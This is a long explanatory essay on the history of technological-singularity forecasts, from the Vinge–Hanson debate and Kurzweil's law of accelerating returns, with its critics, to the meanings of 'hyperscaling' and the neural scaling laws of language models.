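Vinge emphasized the gap between human and superhuman minds. In 2007 he wrote that events after the singularity are as unimaginable to us "as opera is to a flatworm". Critics had already focused on this gap in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Hanson, 1998). Hanson invited 34 people to comment, and 13 did. Vinge replied to them, and an open debate followed on the mailing list of the Extropians, a group of technological optimists. In Vinge's experience, people usually doubted that machines could reach the human level at all, but these critics mostly doubted that superhuman minds would be unknowable.

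Hanson argued that a more capable mind need not be incomprehensible to a less capable one. A goldfish does not understand people because it cannot think abstractly, but people can, and they have theories of computation, language and behaviour that apply to minds very different from their own. A creature that can reason in general terms can learn at least the outline of how a more capable mind works, even if slowly.

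Hal Finney questioned the comparison even for insects in a 1998 post to the Extropians email list. A butterfly has no idea what a person is, but it treats people as large animals to avoid, often rightly. Lice and cockroaches thrive around people. Finney concluded that we might likewise predict those parts of superhuman behaviour that we can describe in our own terms. His examples leave out the cases in which an insect's model fails. A cockroach that has learned to avoid feet cannot anticipate insecticide, and humans might similarly predict a good deal about superhuman machines but miss what matters most to humans.

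Others objected that "unpredictable" does not mean that every outcome is equally likely. The physicist Michael Nielsen pointed out that the laws of physics and the theory of computation make some things impossible for any intelligence, and Vinge agreed that some clearly stated goals would remain unattainable. Nick Bostrom thought that the values of the first superintelligence would help people predict what it did, and that its creators could influence those values. He added that if people could know nothing about the results, they would have no reason to steer events. This is a difficulty for Vinge's own paper, in which he urges people to set the initial conditions well. Doing so only makes sense if they can foresee some of the effects.

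Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson. His basic claim was that superhuman intelligence would produce forms of progress that are "qualitatively less understandable" than earlier ones. His intuition still favored the stronger version of this claim, but he had come to take a more moderate view seriously. On that view, a superhuman mind might have a conscious part not much deeper than a person's, which drew on an extraordinarily good intuition. Such a mind would extend how human minds already work and would be fairly easy to imagine. When Hanson later published an article on the economics of the singularity, Vinge praised its "spectacular insights", which is hard to reconcile with the idea that everything beyond the singularity is unknowable.

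Another objection came from Michael Lorrey, who suggested on the mailing list that the singularity is really a horizon. As people become more capable they see further ahead, so they never reach it. Vinge agreed that a person who became superhuman would see it that way, but he preferred "singularity" because he expected a change as great as that from chimpanzee to human, after which it might be unclear whether the same person still existed. He compared this to an embryo of a few cells becoming a child. His concession, however, makes an event's unpredictability depend on who is trying to foresee it.

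Once "unknowable" was softened, Hanson thought the main dispute was about timing. He read Vinge as claiming that progress speeds up as the processors behind it get faster. He objected that economic growth had accelerated enormously over a hundred thousand years although human brains ran no faster, and that computers had since become far faster without much effect on growth. Finney replied that computers still did too small a share of the world's thinking to matter, but would do most of it within decades. Hanson answered that even then the world might double its output every two years, and he was not sure that was fast enough for Vinge. That is growth of about 41 percent a year, compared with a few percent since the Industrial Revolution.

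The researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky had offered a more explicit mechanism, in which computers do the work of making computers faster. With an initial doubling time of two years, computing power would become infinite after four years. Hanson objected that adding researchers had not shortened doubling times in the past. Bloom and colleagues later confirmed this for Moore's law. Yudkowsky answered that he had meant the example as an illustration of feedback, not a technical argument.

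Hanson gave up trying to hold a focused debate. He complained that Vinge seemed to mean by "singularity" only that big changes will come when we get superhumans, and that Vinge would not defend his opinions about how soon or how fast. This is a little unfair to the 1993 paper, which argues for a date and for a runaway, but it fairly describes what was left of the concept once Vinge had reduced it to his two basic points.

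### What failure would look like

Vinge treated the singularity as one scenario among several. When asked for his odds in September 1998, he ranked a very sudden takeoff as most likely and no singularity as second, ahead of intelligence amplification. In 1993 he had already described how the singularity might not happen. Chips become harder to design as they grow more complex, and if engineers could not automate the design work, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s. Some machines would be very powerful, but none would ever "wake up". This period might seem like a golden age, but progress would end there.

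By 1998 he thought that software was the likeliest obstacle. He summed up the problem in a half-serious law, "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law". The most that a software system can achieve, S, rises only with the logarithm of the power of its hardware, H:

S = k·ln H

Vinge admitted that he had not said how to measure S. Even so, the formula does not imply stagnation. If H grows exponentially, S grows linearly. Suppose that better software also speeds up hardware research, so that the percentage growth rate of H is proportional to S. Then

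d(ln H)/dt = A·S = A·k·ln H

and S grows exponentially while H grows doubly exponentially, as in Ord's example. For progress to stop, the design work must also become harder faster than the software improves, which is what Vinge had imagined in 1993.

Vinge (2007), in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, worked this out in more detail for a talk at the Long Now Foundation. In his "Age of Failed Dreams" scenario, ever larger software projects fail, and some have to be abandoned. Customers stop wanting faster chips because nobody can use them properly, so manufacturers slow down and Moore's law ends, perhaps with no physical barrier in sight. Data storage and other simple, regular hardware stagnate last.

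He then sketched three futures for humanity without the singularity. In one, environmental stress brings back nuclear confrontation, and a single "bad afternoon" destroys civilisation. In another, population settles at around 3 billion and education makes a long golden age possible. The third is a cycle of disasters and recoveries, which he found more plausible than the golden age. He recommended self-sufficient settlements in space as the best protection. Vinge still considered the singularity the most likely non-catastrophic outcome. Asked how long AI systems would be clever enough to exterminate humanity but not yet wise enough to keep it around, he answered "About four hours", according to the Long Now Foundation's *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (2007).

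### Vinge's signs and the record to 2026

Clock speeds leveled off roughly when hardware did in Vinge's failure scenario, but because of heat rather than the difficulty of design. Chip designers had automated much of their work, and one contributor to the 1998 debate doubted that anyone could design a new chip without using earlier ones. Demand has moved in the opposite direction to Vinge's scenario, with spending on AI hardware rising fast. Moore's law has weakened, but not for reasons that would point to an Age of Failed Dreams.

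Vinge's best prediction was about software. In 1998 he wrote that he would bet against the singularity if programming remained a deterministic branch of engineering. If powerful hardware led to unpredictable, biological methods, the singularity was probably coming, and within ten or fifteen years people might best describe the most powerful systems in animal terms. In *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, Vinge (2005) mentioned neural networks and expected programming to become partly "an exercise in training/teaching". He also expected such software to waste far more computing power than programmers did in 2005. In 2012, within the period he had given, a neural network won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Developers of the leading AI models of 2026 train neural networks instead of writing out their behaviour line by line.

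This shows that Vinge foresaw the method, but it is weaker evidence for a runaway. Trained systems may also obey Murphy's Counterpoint, and Thorstad's examples of linear gains from exponential computing power fit the pattern it predicts. But METR's time horizons don't show the plateau we would expect under Vinge's failure scenario. Large software failures are weak evidence either way, because Vinge expected some even on the way to the singularity.

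The economic signs have been slower to appear. Vinge wrote in 1993 that predictions of true technological unemployment were finally coming true. American unemployment averaged about 6.9 percent that year and had fallen to about 3.5 percent by the end of 2019. AI systems did little commercial work before then, so the fall shows only that Vinge was early. In 1998 he added that the most effective research organisations should stop suffering crippling shortages of scientists and engineers. For chips at least, the need for researchers kept growing up to 2014.

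Vinge's forecast runs to the end of 2030, and whether it comes true depends on what counts as greater-than-human intelligence. In 2007 he meant creatures that surpass people "in every intellectual and creative dimension". *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a 2026 philosophy paper, discusses Susan Schneider's distinction between superintelligence, which exceeds human ability in nearly every domain, and "savant" AI, which is superhuman at some things and far below human ability at others. A savant system does not meet Vinge's definition, but it could still speed up progress if AI research were among its strengths. Uneven abilities also support Hanson's objection to the ladder from goldfish to human to superhuman, since people may understand a machine's weaknesses but not what it does best.

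Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, allowed that a gradual rise of such systems might leave no single moment to call the singularity. In a hard takeoff, the whole transition might take less than 100 hours and come without obvious warning. In a soft takeoff, which he thought much safer, it would take years, and people might disagree about when it began and ended.

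## Ray Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Vinge based his dates on computer hardware and never gave a growth law for technology as a whole, but the American inventor Ray Kurzweil did. His "law of accelerating returns" is the most ambitious claim of exponential growth, because it holds that all technology grows exponentially and that the growth rate itself rises. Kurzweil introduced the law in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) added equations and a definition of the singularity, and his bestseller *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) made both famous.

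Kurzweil began studying trends to decide when to launch his own products. He told the website Edge that most inventors fail because the market is not ready for what they make.

### From chips to all of evolution

Kurzweil turned Moore's law into a general law by widening it several times. He first replaced the number of transistors on a chip with the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys, which let him include machines without transistors. He plotted 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century and divided them into five "paradigms": electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. In 1998, the roboticist Hans Moravec had similarly extended the curve to machines that predate the integrated circuit.

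Kurzweil's points curved upwards on a logarithmic plot because the doubling time of computing per dollar had shortened, from three years between 1910 and 1950 to two years between 1950 and 1966 and about one year by 2001. He also found exponential growth in DNA sequencing, computer memory, communications and the number of computers on the internet. He then extended the law to evolution, from the first cells to the World Wide Web, and claimed that the rate of "paradigm shifts" was doubling every decade. The evidence for this extension is weaker than the evidence for computing, because anyone can measure a computer's cost and speed, but the number of paradigm shifts in a century depends on what the person counting considers important.

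In Kurzweil's law, growth accelerates through feedback. Each stage of evolution produces better methods, which help to create the next stage, as when engineers use computers to design faster computers. Success also attracts money, which speeds up growth further. In Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004), Kurzweil adds that innovators try to improve things by multiples, so improvements multiply instead of adding up.

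Kurzweil accepts that every individual technology follows an S-curve, but argues that a new one takes over when the old one approaches its limit, so the chain as a whole stays exponential. Suppose each technology improves performance a hundredfold before it levels off, and a successor takes over every 20 years. Performance then grows by an average of 26 percent a year, whatever the shape of the individual curves. If the next two technologies need only 15 and 10 years, average growth rises to 36 and then 58 percent. But if they still take 20 years each and improve performance only tenfold and then threefold, the chain levels off like one large S-curve. The law therefore holds only if successors arrive on time and offer as much improvement as the technologies they replace.

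Kurzweil expects exponential growth to continue because he thinks technology will not run out of the resources it needs. Rabbits that reach a new continent multiply until they run out of food, but in his view technology draws on its own earlier results and on human ingenuity. He thought the physical limits of matter and energy would not constrain this growth before the twenty-second century. He predicted that Moore's law would end by 2019 and that three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes, would take over. Moore's law did weaken in the 2010s, but nanotubes have not replaced silicon.

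### An exponential of an exponential

Kurzweil's model has two main quantities, the power of computers per dollar, V, and the world's knowledge of how to build them, W. He assumes that power is proportional to knowledge and that computers add to knowledge in proportion to their power:

V = c₁·W

dW/dt = c₂·V

Here c₁ and c₂ are constants. Knowledge then grows in proportion to itself, which gives ordinary exponential growth. To explain why growth speeds up, he adds spending on computers, which grows exponentially at a rate g. Combining the constants into c gives

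dW/dt = c·e^(gt)·W

so that

W = W₀·exp[(c/g)·(e^(gt) − 1)]

This is a double exponential, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially. Kurzweil made an algebra error and got a formula that grows only as e^(Ct²). Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2010), gives the same form. The error does not affect whether the singularity is infinite, because both functions are finite at every date.

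The formula that Kurzweil fitted to his 49 machines is a true double exponential. For the year y, it gives the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys as

10^(6 × 3.4^((y − 1900)/100) − 11)

| Year | Calculations per second for $1,000 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0.00001 | 4.1 years |
| 1950 | 1.2 | 2.2 years |
| 2000 | 2.5 × 10⁹ | 14 months |
| 2026 | 1.1 × 10¹⁷ | 11 months |
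| 2045 | 2.4 × 10²⁴ | 8 months |
| 2100 | 2 × 10⁵⁸ | 4 months |

The numbers become enormous but never infinite. Kurzweil writes that mathematically there is "no discontinuity, no rupture", and that growth only appears infinite from a human perspective.

Kurzweil's formula predicts that computing per dollar will grow by a factor of about 2.2 a year in 2026, up from 1.8 in 2000, but Genewein and colleagues report a recent trend of only about 1.5. Growth is still exponential, but it is slower than the formula's rate for 2000. If computing per dollar had grown by a factor of 1.5 every year since 2000, $1,000 would now buy about a thousandth of the computing that the formula predicts. Kurzweil was right that computing would keep getting cheaper as Moore's law weakened, but the growth rate has not kept rising, as it must under his law but not under ordinary exponential growth.

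Sandberg asks why spending in the model grows at a fixed rate, regardless of knowledge. If knowledge makes the economy richer, people can spend more on computers, so spending should depend on knowledge. If the two are proportional, dW/dt is proportional to W². This is hyperbolic growth with p = 2, and it reaches infinity on a definite date. In a discussion with Vinge and Moravec that Sandberg quotes, Kurzweil replied that he saw no good theoretical reason for an exponent above 1. He suggested x·log(x) instead, arguing that a network with twice as many users serves twice as many people but is only slightly more useful to each of them. Growth at that rate is double exponential, as in Ord's example. He also tentatively ruled out anything faster, because he thought infinite information so unlikely.

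Some of his popular examples are easy to mistake for hyperbolic growth. In 2005 he wrote that the whole twentieth century's progress amounted to about 20 years at the rate of 2000, and that people would make the same amount again in 14 years, and then again in seven. The historian Michael Bess objects that this leads to absurdity if taken literally (Bess, in *Appendix L*). If every interval were half as long as the last, infinitely many would fit into 28 years, and progress would become infinite in 2028. But Kurzweil claimed that the rate of progress doubles every decade. On that assumption, the intervals are about 12½, 6½, 4½ and 3½ years. The first two are close to 14 and 7, but later ones shrink by much less than half each time, and their sum grows without limit.

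### Why 2045

The curve has no special point, so Kurzweil had to choose one to call the singularity. In 2001 he defined the singularity as technological change so rapid and profound that it is "a rupture in the fabric of human history". In 2005 he called it a future period when change will be so fast and its effects so deep that human life will be "irreversibly transformed". *Review of Kurzweil The Singularity is Near*, on the forum LessWrong, notes that this definition is vaguer than earlier ones, which required the arrival of machine superintelligence.

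Kurzweil dates the singularity more precisely than he defines it. He chose 2045 because he expected the machine intelligence created in that year to be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005. He also expected machines to overtake the combined computing capacity of human brains in the early 2030s, but decided that this would not yet expand intelligence profoundly enough to count as the singularity. If he had set the threshold at equality with humanity, his date would have been more than ten years earlier. Still, the curve is so steep that the exact threshold has little effect on the date. In the 2001 formula, a threshold a thousand times lower than the computing available in 2045 is reached only seven years earlier, in 2038.

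The other well-known date is 2029, when he expects machines to reach the human level. In the 2005 book, the test was whether a computer could pass for a person in conversation. *Machines of Loving Grace (2025)*, a critical account of his ideas, quotes a much stronger version, in which AI will "do everything that any human being can do". A system could pass the conversation test without being able to do this. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil reaffirmed both 2029 and 2045.

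Neither date follows from the computing trend alone. Kurzweil acknowledged that hardware is necessary but not sufficient, and expected much of the software to come from studying the brain. He predicted that scanners would improve exponentially and that by 2030 robots the size of blood cells would map the brain from inside. In 2006 he expected scientists to work out within about twenty years how each of the brain's several hundred regions operates, but they have not done so. The most capable AI systems of 2026 came from training neural networks on large amounts of data, so progress towards the 2029 forecast has come mostly from a different method than the one he described.

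Kurzweil's forecasts for particular products have been less reliable than those for general trends. In *Accelerating Intelligence*, he predicted that computers would "disappear" by 2009 because glasses and contact lenses would project images directly onto the retina, but people were still using ordinary screens that year. Even if he had been right about the growth of computing, he could not have predicted from it which products engineers would build or whether anybody would buy them.

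### S-curves and the missing knee

The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis, a persistent critic of Kurzweil, argues in *The Singularity Myth* (2006) that nothing in nature follows a pure exponential, and that Kurzweil mistakes the early part of logistic curves for exponentials. He adds that the correlation coefficients on Kurzweil's charts do not show that an exponential fits best, because a poor fit can also have a high correlation.

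Kurzweil had already replied to the general objection in his book, under the heading "The Criticism from Malthus". He accepts that growth will eventually level off, but only long after the singularity, and he expects new S-curves to replace old ones until then. Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, answers that a chain of S-curves usually forms a larger S-curve. The discovery of the stable chemical elements, for example, came in four waves over three centuries and then ended. This example shows that a chain of S-curves can end, but not that the one in computing is close to ending.

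Modis estimates how close the end is from the "knee" of the curve, the point where Kurzweil says exponential growth becomes explosive. Modis and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter object that an exponential has no knee. It grows by the same percentage everywhere, and the apparent bend depends on the scale of the chart. For example, if a quantity doubles every year, its curve stays in the bottom tenth of a chart that ends in year 10 until nearly year 7. On a chart that ends in year 20, it stays there until nearly year 17, so what looked like an explosion in year 10 now looks flat.

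In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'* (2006), Kurzweil concedes the mathematical point about the knee of the curve but says that the consequences of growth still change. When the early internet grew from 10,000 to 80,000 computers, only a few thousand scientists cared. Growth from 10 million to 80 million was just as fast in percentage terms, but it changed how ordinary people lived. This is a good reply, and it makes the knee depend on how growth affects people rather than on the shape of the curve. To say when growth becomes explosive, a forecaster has to know how much of something it takes to change people's lives, which the curve cannot show.

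Modis accepts this meaning for the sake of argument and tries to use it against Kurzweil. From the histories of American oil, world population and Moore's law, he concludes that growth seriously affects society only after reaching at least a few percent of its ceiling. If computing has reached that stage, he reasons, less than a hundredfold increase remains. He calculates that supercomputers would level off below 10²⁵ operations a second, whereas Kurzweil expected them to reach 10⁵⁰ eventually.

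This argument is weak. It relies on only three cases, and for Moore's law Modis had to assume the ceiling because nobody had observed it. Computing is a counterexample. Cheap computers were changing office work by the mid-1980s, and the number of transistors on the best circuits has since doubled about eighteen times, an increase of more than 100,000-fold.

Modis also tends to set ceilings too low. In 2012 he wrote that the rush to join the internet had ended for the time being. He expected users to level off at 72 percent of Americans and, outside the United States and the European Union, at 33 percent of people after a decade of growth. He allowed for a second wave of growth after a pause of about ten years, but growth did not pause, and by 2023 about two thirds of the world's population was online. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues found the same error in other S-curve forecasts.

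### Hand-picked milestones

Kurzweil's best-known chart, "Countdown to Singularity", shows important events from the origin of life to the personal computer. It plots how long ago each event happened against the time until the next one, on two logarithmic axes. The points lie close to a straight line, so events appear to come ever faster.

The biologist PZ Myers objected in 2009 that Kurzweil had picked many of the early events arbitrarily. A chart could include or leave out countless events between the first animals and the first humans, and the choice determines the gaps between events. Kurzweil's 2005 book already contained a possible answer, another chart based on 15 lists compiled by others, which also gave a straight line.

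Those lists came from Modis, who says they were not independent. Two depended heavily on the others. A Nobel laureate had supplied the events for one of these without dates, and Modis had added the dates himself. The other consisted of Modis's own guesses. A third list was a class assignment that a biology professor had posted online. Kurzweil reached 15 by counting an average of 13 of the lists as another source. The 15-list chart therefore answers the charge that Kurzweil chose the events himself, but agreement among these lists is much weaker evidence than agreement among 15 independent ones would be.

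Even independent lists could share a bias, because people remember recent events better than distant ones. Modis recalls someone telling him he should have included Facebook, which was "just as important as the Internet". He doubted that anyone would think so in a thousand years. If each generation overrates its own events, history will always seem to be speeding up.

### Why the singularity is always near

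Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, made a related objection in *The Singularity Is Always Near* (The Technium, 2006). The chart measures time backwards from the present, so its line always points to a singularity now. The blogger Kevin Drum had extended the line to the day he was writing and found that the singularity should already have arrived. Kelly argued that Benjamin Franklin would have found the same thing in 1800.

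For example, suppose that one notable event occurs every year, so history does not accelerate. Someone listing these events remembers fewer of them the further back they go, and includes only those from 8, 16, 32, 64, 128, 256 and 512 years ago. The most recent event has no row in the table because no later event follows it on the list.

| Years before the chart | Years to the next event on the list | Date, if drawn in 1800 | Date, if drawn in 2000 |
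|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 256 | 1288 | 1488 |
| 256 | 128 | 1544 | 1744 |
| 128 | 64 | 1672 | 1872 |
| 64 | 32 | 1736 | 1936 |
| 32 | 16 | 1768 | 1968 |
| 16 | 8 | 1784 | 1984 |

The gap is always half the age of the event, so both charts show a perfectly straight line. The gaps shrink to nothing in the year each chart is drawn, so each person sees a singularity in their own year, 1800 or 2000, although nothing has sped up.

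The result depends on each person choosing a new list. Suppose instead that the events in the last column were the only important ones. By 1800, only two of them would have happened, in 1488 and 1744. They are 256 years apart, and if each later gap is half the one before, infinitely many events fit in by 2000. A forecaster in 1800 who knew this pattern would have predicted a singularity in 2000, not in 1800. Kelly's objection therefore depends on the suspicion that people choose milestones from their own point of view, which is reasonable given how Modis compiled his lists.

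Kurzweil called Drum's extension "utterly invalid". He said that a forecaster can extend a line only when the time axis is linear, and that the chart was meant to show only that paradigm shifts had accelerated in the past. He also agreed that the singularity is not a discrete event. He compared it to the event horizon of a black hole, beyond which it is hard to see, rather than the infinite point at the centre. This is a fair defence of the 2045 date, but it means that the "Countdown to Singularity" chart does not support it.

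After Kelly's essay gained new readers on Substack in early 2026, one of them objected that a steady underlying trend can still cause an abrupt change in how society is organised, as steady cooling turns water to ice. A reply that appears to be from Kelly agreed and said that such a transition could come "any day now". An exponential curve shows only how fast something grows, so it cannot rule out an abrupt change once there is enough of it.

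### Modis's missing milestones

Modis also used his milestones to test the acceleration directly. He assumed that all of them were equally important, and that each made the world more complex by an amount inversely proportional to the time until the next. He then fitted an exponential curve and a logistic curve to this measure. *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (Modis, 2024) reports when each curve predicted new milestones after the internet. The exponential predicted them in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, while the logistic predicted none until 2033 and the next in 2078. Modis saw nothing comparable to the internet, DNA or nuclear energy in the years the exponential predicted, so he concluded that it had failed.

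In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, Modis (2025) counts the emergence of AI in 2023 as a milestone on a par with the internet. It came ten years earlier than his curve had predicted. He now expects the next milestone around 2050 and still thinks that change is about to slow down. His new data set includes 25 milestones that he obtained from ChatGPT and then checked and edited.

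The exponential did no better. It predicted the first milestone 14 years too early, and four others that Modis did not find. But it was a much faster curve than Kurzweil's law. Modis's exponential grows with each milestone, not with each year, so the gaps between milestones roughly halve and the predicted dates converge around 2021, which makes the curve a hyperbola in calendar time. If the first new milestone had come in 2009 and the rate had then doubled every decade, as Kurzweil claims, there would have been about three by 2021. The lack of any still counts against Kurzweil, but less strongly than if his law had predicted five, and only if Modis's judgement of what is important is right.

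### Allen's complexity brake

In 2011, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen argued that a "complexity brake" would slow progress in understanding intelligence, because the more scientists learn about the brain, the more detail they find and the harder further progress becomes. Thorstad later made a similar point about research in general. The objection targets the weakest part of Kurzweil's argument, the step from exponential growth in data and computing to an understanding of how minds work.

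Kurzweil answered that the brain's design is much simpler than the brain itself, an argument he had also used against Kelly in 2006. The design is in the genome, which he estimated to hold only 30 to 100 million bytes of information once repetition is removed. A brain's connections contain about a billion times as much, most of it produced by repeatedly applying the same rules. The genome's size limits the length of the instructions, but short instructions can still produce something very hard to understand. Much of what an adult brain can do also comes from experience, which is not in the genome.

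The brake seems real for neuroscience, which has not yet explained the brain as Kurzweil expected it to by now. The argument has held up poorly as a reason to expect slow progress in AI, because engineers found that they could train capable systems without understanding the brain, or even fully understanding the systems themselves. Hofstadter was right that exponentials have no knee, but he has changed his mind about the timing of a singularity. In 2006 he allowed only that one might come in the distant future, but since ChatGPT he has come to expect dramatic change soon.

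### Three schools and nine meanings

By 2007, people were using "singularity" to mean several different things. In an essay that year, Eliezer Yudkowsky divided believers into three schools. Kurzweil's school expects accelerating change that follows smooth, predictable curves, Vinge's expects a future that nobody can foresee, and Good's expects an intelligence explosion.

In their modest forms, the three ideas support each other. Accelerating technology can lead to machines that improve themselves, which makes the future harder to foresee. Yudkowsky argued that the strong forms contradict each other. Kurzweil's 2001 essay forecasts computing milestones for 2049 and 2059, long after he expects machines to overtake people. Nobody can make such forecasts if Vinge is right, and if Good is right, the milestones should arrive much sooner because superhuman machines would be doing the research.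 Vinge's view also conflicts with Good's, because if we can know nothing about the world after superintelligence, we cannot know that an intelligence explosion would continue there.

Kurzweil avoids one of these contradictions by rejecting the strong form of Vinge's claim. He thinks people can reason well enough to say meaningful things about life after the singularity. Kurzweil has more difficulty with Good's argument, because he says machines will create their own successors but extends the same curve through the period when they start doing so. Sandberg's question about spending raises the same problem in mathematical form, since the growth law should change when more of the inputs to research depend on its results.

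In 2010 Sandberg listed nine meanings of the word in the literature.

| Meaning | What happens | Associated with |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology grows exponentially or faster | Kurzweil |
| Self-improving technology | Better technology speeds up the development of the next | Gary Flake |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter systems make themselves smarter still | Good, Yudkowsky |
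| Superintelligence | Something more intelligent than people appears | Singularity Institute |
| Prediction horizon | People can no longer foresee the future | Vinge |
| Phase transition | Society or life takes on a new form of organisation | Heylighen |
| Complexity disaster | Growth makes the system unstable until it reaches a crisis | Sornette |
| Inflection point | Growth stops speeding up and starts to slow | Modis |
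| Infinite progress | Progress becomes infinite in a finite time | Hardly anyone |

Only the last of these requires a mathematical singularity, and Sandberg found few people, if any, who thought it plausible. He regretted that the word had led critics to dismiss the whole subject as unphysical. Some of the other meanings are nearly opposite. If two people predict a singularity in 2045, one may mean an inflection point, when progress begins to slow down, while the other may mean accelerating change, when progress becomes too fast to follow.

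The models behind these meanings also vary widely in quality. Sandberg describes one in which Gerald Hawkins used five data points to predict when humanity will make its next great "mindsteps". Each gap between mindsteps is a quarter as long as the one before, so the dates converge on 2053.

Amnon Eden, a computer scientist who co-edited the book containing Modis's 2012 chapter, defined the singularity by three elements: acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence. Thorstad later used a similar definition, in which self-improving machines accelerate until they cause a fundamental break in human history. Earlier accounts don't all include Eden's three elements. Good describes superintelligence and an explosion but says little about a general acceleration of technology. Von Neumann, as Ulam reports him, describes acceleration and a break but not superintelligence. Kurzweil describes acceleration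 and superintelligence, but by his own account the break exists only from a human point of view, so his prediction of a singularity, the most famous one, does not quite meet Eden's definition read strictly.

### "Exponential" as a business word

Kurzweil's ideas reached company managers partly through Singularity University, which he and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis announced in 2009. It was an unaccredited private institute that ran a ten-week summer programme and shorter courses for executives. Companies such as Autodesk helped fund it. It aimed to teach leaders to apply "exponential technologies" to humanity's great problems.

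Calling a whole technology exponential leaves out which quantity is growing and the unit used to measure it. It also implies that everything about the technology, including its usefulness and profits, will keep doubling. Kurzweil at least drew his curves and named their units. In business language, "exponential" came to mean little more than fast-growing and promising, and a company could apply the word to itself without measuring anything.

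## Hyper-scaling, from data centres to AI models

Like "exponential", "hyperscale" is now a common business word, but it began in engineering. It has no agreed scholarly definition. Engineers use it for a way of building data centres, and management writers use it for a way of growing companies. In AI, hyper-scaling means improving models by using ever more computing power. Each group expects a very different return from an extra unit of input, and in AI the return is surprisingly small.

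### Three uses of one word

A hyperscale data centre is one that its owner can keep enlarging as demand rises, at a cost almost in proportion to the capacity added. The older way to get more computing power was to buy a bigger machine, but the price of big machines tends to rise faster than their power. Companies such as Google and Amazon instead connected thousands of cheap, nearly identical servers, and wrote software that divides the work among them and keeps running when some fail. This suits web search and online shopping, because one customer's request hardly depends on another's. Training an AI model is harder to divide because the chips have to exchange results constantly, so AI data centres need much faster connections between machines.

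The word "hyperscaler" can mean either one of these data centres or a company that runs them. IBM (2024) illustrates the confusion with the sentence "The hyperscaler created the hyperscaler."

In management theory, *Hyperspecialization and Hyperscaling* (Giustiziero, Kretschmer and colleagues, 2021) took the term from consultants and built a model around it. The model assumes that the value a company produces is proportional to r^σ, where r is the size of its resources. In a typical factory business, σ is below 1, so each further unit of resources adds less value. In a typical digital business, σ is above 1, because software costs almost nothing to copy and a network with more users is worth more to each of them. Such a company gains most by putting all its resources into one activity, so it becomes both very large and very specialised. The paper's example is Scale AI, which labels data for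 other companies' AI systems. It could develop AI products itself, but only by taking resources away from labelling, which benefits from scale.

In business, "hyper-scaling" can also mean, more loosely, growth at the expense of efficiency. Reid Hoffman and Chris Yeh recommended this in their book *Blitzscaling* (2018) for markets where the first company to become big may keep most of the customers. A company that does this is gambling that it will win the market, whereas in the model of Giustiziero and colleagues, growth itself makes the company more productive.

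The three expectations fit one formula, output = k·input^σ, with different exponents. The table uses 1.2 only as an example of an exponent above 1.

| Use of the word | Input | Output | Exponent σ | Effect of doubling the input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre design | Spending on servers | Computing capacity | About 1 | Output × 2 |
| Digital company | The company's resources | Value produced | 1.2 | Output × 2.3 |
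| AI model | Computing power for training | Accuracy (the inverse of error) | 0.05 | Output × 1.035 |

### The 2020 scaling laws

The exponent in the last row comes from research at OpenAI on language models. These models learn by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Their error, or loss, is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model with a loss of 2 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among about 7.4 (e²) equally likely tokens.

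Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that this loss falls as a power law when developers increase the size of the model, the amount of training data or the computing power. Some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. The shape of the network, such as its width and depth, made little difference within a wide range. For computing power C, the law is

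L ∝ C^(−0.05)

*Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) attributes the influence of these scaling laws to the range over which they hold, not the size of their exponents. Before paying for a very expensive model, developers could train a few small ones and extend the line to estimate how well the expensive model would predict text.

The first version of the laws led to a poor division of computing between model size and training text. Training takes roughly C = 6·N·D operations, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and D is the number of training tokens. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Kaplan and colleagues concluded that N should grow as C^0.73 and D only as C^0.27. With ten times the computing, a developer would build a model 5.4 times as large and train it on 1.9 times as much text. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind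 repeated the analysis with larger models and a more careful training set-up, and found that the same tenfold increase should make both N and D about 3.2 times as large. OpenAI had therefore trained GPT-3, its leading model of 2020, on too little text for its size. DeepMind confirmed the correction with Chinchilla, which performed better than an earlier DeepMind model that used about the same computing. Chinchilla had a quarter as many parameters but trained on more than four times as much text.

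A smooth fit over a wide range had still led to expensive mistakes. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a survey which found that scaling-law estimates are hard to reproduce and that those based on small models are unreliable. But the laws had appealed to people mainly as a way to predict large models from small ones.

### What an exponent of 0.05 means

Increasing computing power tenfold multiplies the error by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, a cut of about 11 percent. Halving the error takes 2^(1/0.05) = 2²⁰, or about a million, times the computing power. The last column of the table assumes that the computing power used to train leading models grows fourfold a year. In *AI’s Scale*, MacKenzie (2026) cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that this computing power has grown four- to fivefold a year since the early 2010s.

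| Increase in computing | Error remaining | Years at fourfold growth |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 89% | 1.7 |
| 100 times | 79% | 3.3 |
| 1,000 times | 71% | 5.0 |
| 1,000,000 times | 50% | 10.0 |

In *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, Ord describes a paradox. The computing required rises with the 20th power of the accuracy, and computer scientists would rarely call a problem tractable if its computing requirements grew this fast. Yet AI improved quickly, because companies increased the computing exponentially.

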